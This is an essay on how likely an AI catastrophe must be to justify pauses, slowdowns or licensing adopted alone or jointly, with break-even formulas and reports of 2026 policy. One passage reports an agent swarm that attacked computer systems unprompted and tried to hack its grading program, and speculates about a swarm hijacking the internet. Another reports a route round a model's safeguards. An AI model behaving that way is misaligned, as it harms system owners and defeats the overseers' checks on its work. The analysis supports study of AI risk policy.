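# How likely must an AI catastrophe be to justify restrictions adopted alone or jointly?

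## Who can restrict AI and what is now proposed

A restriction on advanced AI is a rule or promise that keeps developers from building the most capable systems as fast as they otherwise would. Proposals range from a delay that one company imposes on itself to a treaty between the United States and China. Each reduces revenue and military or commercial advantage, and delays whatever good the systems would do. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think AI could otherwise cause a catastrophe. Whether they should accept them depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on who else accepts the restriction.

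Two kinds of event count as a catastrophe. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, and people can no longer stop or correct the systems. In mass-casualty misuse, people remain in charge but use AI to kill on a large scale, for example to help build a biological weapon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names loss of control and bioterrorism among the main risks of AI, along with cyberattacks and serious economic disruption. Mass unemployment would be grave, but it falls outside the definition.

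The definition leaves some cases unclear. Amodei describes an incident in 2026, involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster by any ordinary standard, but it might kill no one. Anyone estimating the chance of catastrophe has to decide first whether to count such an event.

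The catastrophe probability is the chance of a catastrophe over a stated period if nobody adopts the restriction in question. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it. He is surely right, and restrictions would be pointless if the odds were fixed. But to judge what a restriction achieves, we still need to estimate the odds without it.

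### Pauses, slowdowns and licences

A pause temporarily stops some kind of AI development. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and about a thousand others called in an open letter for a six-month pause on developing advanced systems (Kahn, 2023).

A slowdown, which Amodei calls pacing, lets development continue at a lower speed. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align each one (get it to do what people intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

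Under a licensing rule, a developer needs permission from an authority before it trains or releases a system above a certain threshold, and the authority can refuse or attach conditions. The rule's effect depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has drafted a treaty with a very low threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would cover any cluster of computers with the power of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI work. MIRI chose the figure to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. The treaty aims at prohibition, but a licensing authority would face the same tradeoff, because a lower threshold covers more of the dangerous work and much more of the harmless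 work.

In practice, licensing, slowdowns and pauses overlap. A licensing office can impose a pause by granting no licences, or a slowdown by taking six months over every application.

A single developer can adopt any of these restrictions for itself except licensing, which requires an authority with power over others. It can delay a model or decline to train one, but it cannot bind its competitors. A government can bind every developer on its territory. It cannot legislate for developers elsewhere, but it can hinder some of them through export controls on chips. Developers can also act together, within what competition law allows, and governments can act together by treaty. A restriction is unilateral if one firm or country adopts it whatever the others do, and coordinated if several adopt it together, by agreement or under a common rule.

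Suppose four equally advanced laboratories each do a quarter of the world's most dangerous AI research, and one of them stops for a year. Its customers and some of its engineers move to the other three, and when it restarts it is a year behind. The danger falls by less than a quarter, because the other three continue their own work and take over part of the work that stopped. If all four stopped together, none would lose ground to the others, and the danger from all of them would be much smaller for that year.

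This arithmetic is simplified, because a laboratory that is well ahead of the rest, or unusually reckless, accounts for a disproportionate share of the danger, and its decision to stop might persuade others to stop too. Still, the basic problem is the same for countries as for laboratories. A higher probability of catastrophe is needed to justify stopping alone than to justify stopping together.

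### How things stand in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, including Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios reported that the signatories explicitly accept that no single laboratory can slow down alone without too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

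The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), written when there were 1,376 signatories, summarized the request more strongly, as a call to slow AI development until people can be sure of controlling it. But the passage it quotes says only that society "may need the option to buy time". Someone could therefore sign and still think the probability of catastrophe is too low to justify slowing down today. At least a quarter of the signatories signed anonymously, according to Deseret News.

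Amodei went further in September. In the first of his two essays, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited the Hugging Face incident and the drastically faster progress of AI since about the summer. He attributed this acceleration mainly to AI systems being increasingly able to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. Now, he argues, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

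His plan has three steps, which differ in how many others must take part. The step he calls embedded evaluators would have each company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. Under democratic coordination, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks they will sometimes need government support to do this because of legal obstacles. Global coordination would include authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and their compliance can be verified.

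Anthropic committed to only inspection on its own, which places a burden on the company but does not require it to train its models more slowly. All the limits on speed are in the steps that depend on others. This order is sensible if one accepts the four-laboratory example, because rivals are more likely to trust a promise to slow down when outsiders are already inspecting the company. It also means Anthropic's commitment is weak evidence that its leaders think catastrophe is likely enough to justify slowing down alone.

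In November Amodei followed with an outline for American legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and would provide for pacing the most advanced development. He presented the outline alongside some voluntary steps by Anthropic in the same direction. He ruled out a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

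The most drastic proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

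What governments and companies have actually agreed to is much milder. On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

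- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may build, and the accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

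A few days earlier Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Some have likened the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, by the White House's account, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. This difference in wording matters less than the fact that, as Berkowitz notes, neither government has made clear what sort of incident would call for using the channel or what it would tell the other. In remarks released on 11 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as still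 in development and gave no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A working channel would let each government warn the other of an accident but would not commit either of them to restraint.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has a wider membership but large gaps. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if the signatories had agreed to slow down, much of the world's most advanced AI development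 would have continued outside the agreement.

### Four positions

Sanders comes closest to the view that a country should restrict AI now, even if it acts alone. His bill would regulate American developers under national law without waiting for China to sign a treaty. In early December he again urged both a pause and a ban, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, December 2026).

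MIRI wants stricter limits than almost anyone but has designed them for states to adopt jointly. Its draft treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China, and require its decisions to be unanimous. The treaty reflects the view that states should restrict AI only together. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" share that premise, though many would presumably find the treaty far too strict.

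Others would keep the lead for now and slow down later, when the danger is nearer and they can afford to lose some of that lead. OpenAI is near this position, at least on timing. In its endorsement of the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company says it expects that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offers to help prepare the means. Amodei also wants to protect the American lead, and to keep the export controls on China that help preserve it, but he wants the slowdown to begin now.

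Trump opposes any government restraint on AI. He has said AI companies should police themselves, and at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. At the same meeting, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

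## Deriving the break-even probability

Someone deciding on a restriction can usually estimate its cost roughly, but knows much less about how likely a catastrophe is. Terrorism analysts face the same difficulty, and some of them calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, did this for three American measures against a repeat of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. A second barrier, which blocks the way to the cockpit when its door is open in flight, is worth its cost if the probability of an otherwise successful attack exceeds 0.5% a year, or one attack in 200 years. For arming pilots, the threshold is 2% a year. Air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, are worth the money only if there would otherwise be more than two such attacks every year.

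The same method works for AI. A minister who cannot say whether the chance of a catastrophe is 5% or 30% may still be fairly sure that it is above 2%, and that is enough to justify some restrictions.

### The formula

Write p for the catastrophe probability and H for the loss if a catastrophe happens. Without the restriction the expected loss is p × H, so a 10% chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of 10. Suppose the restriction eliminates a share f of the probability. The probability falls to p × (1 − f), and the expected loss falls by p × f × H, which is the expected benefit of the restriction. Its cost, C, falls due whether or not a catastrophe was ever coming. So:

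net benefit = p × f × H − C

The break-even probability, p*, is the value of p that makes the net benefit zero:

p* = C / (f × H)

The restriction is worth adopting if p is above this threshold. Doubling the restriction's cost doubles the threshold, and so does halving the risk it removes.

C and H must be in the same units and fall on the same people, and both must cover the same period as p. The period causes the most confusion, because one person may quote a risk per year and another a risk per decade. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, converts between them using the hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in the current month if none has occurred so far. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11%, of a catastrophe that year. By the same arithmetic, a 40% chance over ten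 years is about 5% a year if the hazard is constant.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 and a certain loss of 1 as equally bad. Stewart and Mueller defend this for governments, which can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. Their defence is much weaker for a catastrophe that the government might not survive. A decision-maker who is averse to such risks can enter a larger H, which lowers the threshold.

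### Acting alone and acting together

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. The party making the decision would lose 1 unit under a restriction that everyone accepts. If it adopted the restriction alone, it would lose 2 units, because it would also fall behind its rivals.

The share of risk removed has three parts:

f = e × s × (1 − L)

Here e is the share of the risk that the restriction would remove if everyone took part. The participation share, s, is the fraction of the dangerous activity carried out by those who do take part. Leakage, L, is the fraction of the restrained activity that reappears among those who do not. Let e be 0.5. One of four equal laboratories has a participation share of 0.25, and if three fifths of the work it gives up moves to the other three, L is 0.6. Acting alone, it removes 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05 of the risk. If all four take part, s is 1 and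 there is nobody for the work to leak to, so f is 0.5. The thresholds are:

- jointly, 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%
- alone, 2 / (0.05 × 100) = 40%

Dividing the lone threshold by the joint one gives a general expression for the gap between them:

p* alone / p* joint = (C alone / C joint) × (f joint / f alone)

In the example this is 2 × 10 = 20, with a factor of two from the higher cost of acting alone and a factor of ten from its smaller effect. H cancels, provided both calculations count the same people's losses. Two people can therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand about how bad a catastrophe would be and still agree that acting alone requires a probability twenty times as high as acting jointly does.

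All these inputs are invented, and the leakage figure is especially open to dispute. Leakage could even be negative. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or distil (train their own models on). If L were −0.2 instead of 0.6, the lone restriction would remove 0.15 of the risk, and its threshold would fall from 40% to 13%.

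The value of e depends on the design of the restriction. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion model with two rival countries, borrows a judgement from the AI Futures Project. In its worked example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it would lower this to about 40%. That makes e about 0.47, close to the figure used here. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development, and the probability falls from 75% to 8%, which makes e about 0.89. That model contains no rival, so using 0.89 as the f of a lone restriction would mean assuming that there are no other developers.

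### Only the removable risk counts

People often leave f out. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, did so in a talk described in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*. He put the loss from a bioterrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, and noted that the government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid one. Dividing the spending by the loss gives 1 in 500,000, which Posner took as the annual probability of such a plague implied by the spending. He thought the true probability was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little.

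Dividing C by H alone sets f at 1, which assumes that $2 billion a year would remove the entire risk. If it removed a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1 in 5,000, and Posner's conclusion would hold only if the catastrophe were much more likely. In *The Big One*, a 2007 review of Posner's book, Parson pointed out that if no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however terrible it would be. Parson was fairly forgiving, since Posner meant the ratio only as a rough guide when the numbers were far apart.

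Suppose the head of one of the four AI laboratories believes that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. With a loss of 100, the expected loss is 20. Stopping alone removes only a twentieth of that, so its benefit is 1, which is less than its cost of 2. It is tempting to repeat the earlier mistake and compare that cost with the whole expected loss, which is ten times as large.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, separates the risk that spending can remove from the total risk. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Jones values the remaining life of a typical American at about 120 times a year's consumption by the time the risk arrives. Removing the whole 1% would be worth 1.2 years of national income, so removing half is worth 0.6. If spending could eliminate only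 a tenth of the risk, the best amount to spend would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

Parson raised another problem with the break-even test. It compares a whole precaution with no precaution, so it can show that a four-year pause is better than none when a three-year pause would be better still. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause by both countries cuts the catastrophe probability from 80% to 27% if it lasts one year, to 7% after two, to 2.3% after three and to 1.5% after four, assuming the danger ends once the first country finishes development. Suppose each year of pause costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. The four years together cost 4 and reduce the expected loss by 78.5, but the fourth year costs 1 and reduces it by only 0.8. The length of a pause should therefore be chosen by applying the formula to each further year, using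 that year's extra cost and the extra risk it removes.

### Broken agreements and imitated examples

The joint threshold of 2% assumes that everyone keeps the agreement. Let d be the defection probability, and suppose that a broken agreement is as bad as acting alone, with the same cost of 2 and the same f of 0.05. The expected cost is then an average of the two costs, and the expected share of risk removed is an average of the two shares:

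p* = [(1 − d) × C joint + d × C alone] / ([(1 − d) × f joint + d × f alone] × H)

With d at 0.3, the cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, and the share removed is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365. The threshold is 1.3 / 36.5, or 3.6%. Averaging the two thresholds would give 13%, which is wrong because it ignores how much more good a kept agreement does.

The same derivation applies to a lone restriction that others may copy. Let q be the follow-on probability, the chance that they do copy it. The first mover ends up with the joint cost and effect with probability q, and with the lone cost and effect with probability 1 − q.

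| Case | Expected cost | Expected share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, certain to hold | 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Joint, d = 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.365 | 3.6% |
| Joint, d = 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.095 | 20% |
| Alone, q = 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Alone, q = 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.095 | 20% |
| Alone, nobody follows | 2 | 0.05 | 40% |

An agreement with a 90% chance of collapse has the same threshold as a lone restriction with a 10% chance of attracting followers, since each ends in joint restraint one time in ten. In the table, a 30% chance of defection raises the threshold by less than two percentage points, and the threshold passes 10% only once d reaches about 0.73, so critics of AI treaties may overstate the problem of cheating. A 10% chance of being copied is enough to halve the threshold for a lone restriction. Both results come from the tenfold difference in f, which makes even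 a modest chance of joint restraint dominate the average.

This crude treatment of defection assumes that the party that keeps its word restrains itself to the end, although in practice that party might discover the cheating and resume development. It also treats d and q as fixed when they may depend on p. If developers copy a pause mainly when they are frightened, q will be higher in a dangerous world than in a safe one.

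### When no probability is high enough

Sometimes the formula gives an answer above 100%. This made sense for the air marshals because hijackings can recur, and there could in principle be three in a year. But an irreversible loss of control can happen only once, so a threshold above 100% means that the restriction would not be worth its cost even if the catastrophe were certain.

No probability of catastrophe can justify a restriction if f × H is smaller than C. In the example, the lone restriction removes 0.05 of the risk, so its benefit can never exceed 5, against a cost of 2. If leakage were above 84% instead of 60%, f would drop below 0.02, the largest possible benefit would be less than 2, and no probability would justify stopping alone.

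If all the restrained work reappears elsewhere, f is zero and there is no threshold to calculate. If the work moves to more reckless developers, or if a slowdown lets a dangerous rival catch up, f can be negative. Dividing by a negative f gives a negative threshold, which every probability exceeds, but no probability justifies the restriction, because p × f × H is now a loss on top of the cost. That loss grows as catastrophe becomes more likely.

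Gan's two-country model produces this result for two plausible rules. The first caps monthly risk by slowing the leading country's development whenever the hazard would exceed a set limit. The second imposes a lag by requiring companies to do their research with a model several months old. Counting only the leading country's laboratories, the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 65% under the cap and 68% under the lag. But when a rival country is also racing, the global probability rises from 80% to 97% under the cap and 87% under the lag. A regulator who counted only domestic risk would therefore estimate f at 0.13 for the cap and 0.09 for the lag, when the true figures in the model are −0.21 and −0.09. Both rules delay development mostly in its late stages, so the rival catches up when the systems are most capable and the hazard is highest. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario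 based largely on the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not a forecast, but they show that a restriction can reduce the risk from the developers it covers and still have a negative f.

More evidence of danger cannot justify a restriction of this kind. Its supporters would have to make it cheaper, redesign it or bring in more participants.

### How the developers' risks combine

In the expression e × s × (1 − L), the share of risk removed is proportional to participation. Whether this is correct depends on how the dangers from different developers combine. Economists distinguish three ways individual efforts can produce a shared benefit such as safety.

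Under total effort, protection depends only on the sum of everyone's contributions, as when villagers fill sandbags for a common wall and each bag adds a little to its height. If AI danger works like this, a laboratory that does a quarter of the dangerous work and stops removes about a quarter of the danger that universal restraint would remove, minus leakage. The formula for f describes this case.

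In the weakest-link case, everyone's protection depends on the least careful contributor. If each landowner maintains one stretch of a dyke, water comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the others achieves nothing. AI risk would resemble this if any single developer could cause the catastrophe and a careless one almost certainly would. Three out of four laboratories could then stop without making the world much safer.

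Most real cases probably lie between total effort and the weakest link. Suppose each of the four laboratories has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a laboratory removes its own danger completely by stopping, with no leakage. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 94% if all four carry on, 87.5% if one stops, 75% if two stop, 50% if three stop and zero if all four stop. The first laboratory to stop lowers the chance by about 6 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 50. The last has the largest effect because no other laboratory remains that could cause a catastrophe anyway. If each laboratory's chance were 1% instead of 50%, each would remove about one point whatever the order, and the proportional formula would be nearly exact.

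This matters a good deal for lone restrictions, which are worthwhile only at a high p, where proportionality fails. The 40% threshold is calculated with f = 0.05, where f is the share of the probability itself that the restriction removes. If the lone restriction instead removed 5% of the hazard, its benefit would rise with p at first, peak at about 1.9 when p was near 64%, and then fall, because in a very dangerous world the other developers would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. Since the cost is 2, no probability would be high enough to justify the restriction. The joint threshold would stay at about 2%. An estimate of the reduction in hazard therefore has to be converted into a share of the probability before it goes into the formula.

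Under best shot, a single success is enough for everybody. If several teams look for a vaccine, one team's success also protects the teams that failed. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that builds a safe and very powerful system first and uses it to defend everyone against others' unsafe systems. The front-runner's behaviour would then matter far out of proportion to its share of the work.

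*Agreements Have a Clock* shows how much f depends on when the danger ends. Gan first runs the model on the assumption that the first country to finish development ends the danger for both. A one-year pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, then cuts the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a one-year pause by both countries cuts it to 27%. This makes f 0.64 for the lone pause and 0.66 for the joint one, so acting alone is almost as effective as acting together, and nearly all the difference between the thresholds would come from the cost. Gan also runs the model on the assumption that each country's systems remain a danger until that country has finished its own development. The probability of catastrophe is then 99% without a pause and 94% with the leader's lone pause, so f is about 0.05. A two-year pause by both countries lowers the probability to 7% on the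 first assumption and 79% on the second.

Gan rightly says that the first assumption is substantive and isn't derived from the model. It also suits whoever is in the lead, because it implies that their own care is nearly sufficient.

### Whose losses count

H, and therefore the threshold, depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A firm that counts only its own losses can lose at most everything it has. Suppose that is 10 on a scale where the world's loss is 100, and that the firm itself bears the cost of 1 for stopping jointly or 2 for stopping alone. Its joint threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 20%, and its lone threshold is 2 / (0.05 × 10) = 400%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, the firm would never stop alone. With these costs and effects, no party would stop alone unless it counted a loss of at least 40.

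A lone pause also costs the firm more than it costs society in one respect. Customers who leave the paused laboratory take their business to its rivals, whose gains offset part of its loss. The pause could therefore be worthwhile for the public but ruinous for the firm, which is a reason to expect too little voluntary restraint. Jones argues more generally that AI laboratories impose huge costs on others that they do not pay for, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

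The firm's accounts leave out the value its employees place on their own lives. American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, Jones notes, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual income of about $85,000 per person. An employee could therefore have purely selfish reasons to favour a slowdown that would make no financial sense for the company.

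A state that counts only its own citizens' losses counts more of the harm than a firm does, but less than the world as a whole. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that states act from self-interest, and calculate separate thresholds for pausing when the rival pauses and when it races. They treat the loss of control over a superintelligence as a public cost, because it threatens the developer and its rival alike. Even a selfish government therefore has reason to fear its own success, but it still ignores the harm to foreigners. If a country would bear a quarter of the world's loss, its H is 25, its joint threshold is 8% and its lone threshold is 160%. An agreement is in everyone's interest only if p exceeds every party's threshold, including that of the party with the least to lose from a catastrophe or the most to give up.

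Economists usually adopt the standpoint of a benevolent planner who counts everybody. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that such a planner should be very cautious. In one of their scenarios, an AI takeover carries a tiny risk of immediate extinction and a further risk of extinction fifty years later if people cannot correct the AI's behaviour. The planner accepts AI only if the chance that it proves uncorrectable is below 1.2%. Even on estimates as low as those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting such dangers, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. That figure is for avoiding the whole risk, so a restriction that removed half of it would be worth less.

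Counting people who are not yet born raises H further. In Jones's baseline, which values only people now alive, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of national income a year. This rises to 29.5% if the calculation also includes an equal number of future people, each with twice as much life to lose as today's average American. Including them triples H, which in the running example would lower the joint threshold to 0.7% and the threshold for acting alone to 13%.

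There is no obvious limit to how many future people H should include. If it includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold for any restriction with a positive f approaches zero, however expensive the restriction and however little it does. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, regard this as a reason for democratic governments not to base their policy on the distant future, since doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An enormous H also doesn't help governments choose between restrictions, because the lone threshold in the example remains twenty times the joint one. Where f is negative, a larger H only makes the restriction more harmful.

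## Estimating what a restriction costs, alone and jointly

In the running example, a restriction costs a party 1 unit if everyone accepts it and 2 units if the party acts alone. The unit it loses in either case is the delay cost. Whatever good the restrained systems would have done comes later, including new medicines, economic growth and the developer's own sales. The extra unit is the position cost, which is what the party loses by falling behind rivals who carry on. Writing D for the delay cost and P for the position cost:

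C joint = D

C alone = D + P

An agreement among some of the rivals leaves part of P in place, because those outside it gain on all the members.

Delay mostly postpones benefits. If a technology would raise national income by 10% once in use, getting it a year late costs about 10% of one year's income. Deaths are an exception, because a late cure can't help people who have already died. When one party pauses alone for six months, its losses can last much longer than the pause, because customers who move to a rival may never come back.

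### What a firm loses

A laboratory that stops training new models can keep selling its existing ones, so at first it may lose little revenue. The losses begin when rivals release something better, and their size depends on how much the improvement matters to customers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives one reason to think it may sometimes matter very little. The paper tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a much larger model than earlier public ones, on business case studies. Fable 5 scored 88.0%, against 88.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A customer who needed only that kind of work would have had no reason to leave a company whose best model was Sonnet 4.6. The result could well be different for software engineering, for which Anthropic chiefly marketed Fable 5.

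Fable 5 was also the subject of a restriction on a single firm. Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from the public because of the cybersecurity risk and shared it only with selected organisations, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). It then released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Three days later, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both Fable 5 and the Mythos 5 model. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. The government issued the order because there was a way to get round the safeguards and search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too. If so, the order imposed a position cost and removed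 very little risk, since customers could move to a product with the same weakness.

The interruption was temporary. Comparing Anthropic's sales with OpenAI's before and after the interruption would measure a position cost fairly directly, although losing a product already in use is more disruptive than waiting longer for the next one.

Investment adds to the cost of delay, because a laboratory pays for chips and data centres before it knows what they will earn. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of how a laboratory divides its computing power, the discounted value of a unit of computing power grows by 5.5% a month. At that rate, a month's delay costs nearly twice as much for work due in a year as for work due now. The delay costs much less if the laboratory could not have served more customers by the due date anyway, for instance because its data centres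 were unfinished.

Companies can easily overstate what they lose from a forced delay. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) defines this loss as the value of being free to launch now, minus the present value of being free to launch when the delay ends. If the launch was already worth making, the loss is smaller than the usual discounting calculation gives, because that calculation assumes the firm will launch after the delay whatever happens.

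Suppose a launch costs 60 and would bring in 100 today, for a profit of 40. In a year it would bring in either 130 or 50, with equal probability. A firm committed to launching would then make 70 or lose 10, an average profit of 30, so the delay costs it 10. A firm that can cancel would make 70 or nothing, an average of 35, so the delay costs it 5. In this model the opportunity to launch never expires, but a rival could take the market during a delay, so the result fits a joint delay better than one adopted alone.

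A year's pause may also delay a laboratory's finishing date by less than a year because, as Gan notes, the laboratory has more computing power when it resumes. This doesn't help its position against its rivals if their computing power is growing just as fast.

The loss of staff and influence is harder to express in money. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems may leave a laboratory that has stopped building them, although a pause made for safety may attract others. Governments writing rules are also more likely to listen to the leading developers, so a company that falls behind may lose influence. A company founded to make the whole industry safer might mind that more than losing sales.

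### What a country loses

The economic cost to a country depends largely on whether it restricts building AI or using it. If it restricts building, its own AI industry suffers, but its hospitals and businesses can still buy foreign systems, so its economy may grow almost as fast as before. If it restricts use, it loses the productivity gains even while foreign laboratories keep developing AI.

The largest loss from acting alone can be military. A country that slows down alone could give a rival an advantage in intelligence, cyberattack or weapons design, whereas a joint slowdown that everyone followed would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. The risk of slowing down alone depends on the catch-up time, which is how long a leader can stand still before its nearest rival draws level. Military position has no market price, and two governments with the same facts might value it very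 differently.

Companies might also relocate, taking jobs, tax revenue and expertise with them. There is little evidence on relocation, but much more on a milder response, in which companies stay but withhold products from the country with the stricter rules.

Major technology products typically reach the European Union three to five months after the United States, according to *Consumer waiting game* (Markeviciute, 2025). AI models usually arrive sooner. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation, chiefly data protection law, was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any, though the Act's rules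 for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period. The EU had to wait for the highest-ranked model of the day only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus came 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the start.

Business surveys suggest that delays are a bigger problem. ACT, an industry association, reported in 2025 that six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK faced delayed access to the most advanced models. Both findings could be true, since one late release can affect thousands of firms. But ACT has an interest in lighter regulation. GovAI's count of actual releases is better evidence of how often delays happen, though it does not measure what they cost.

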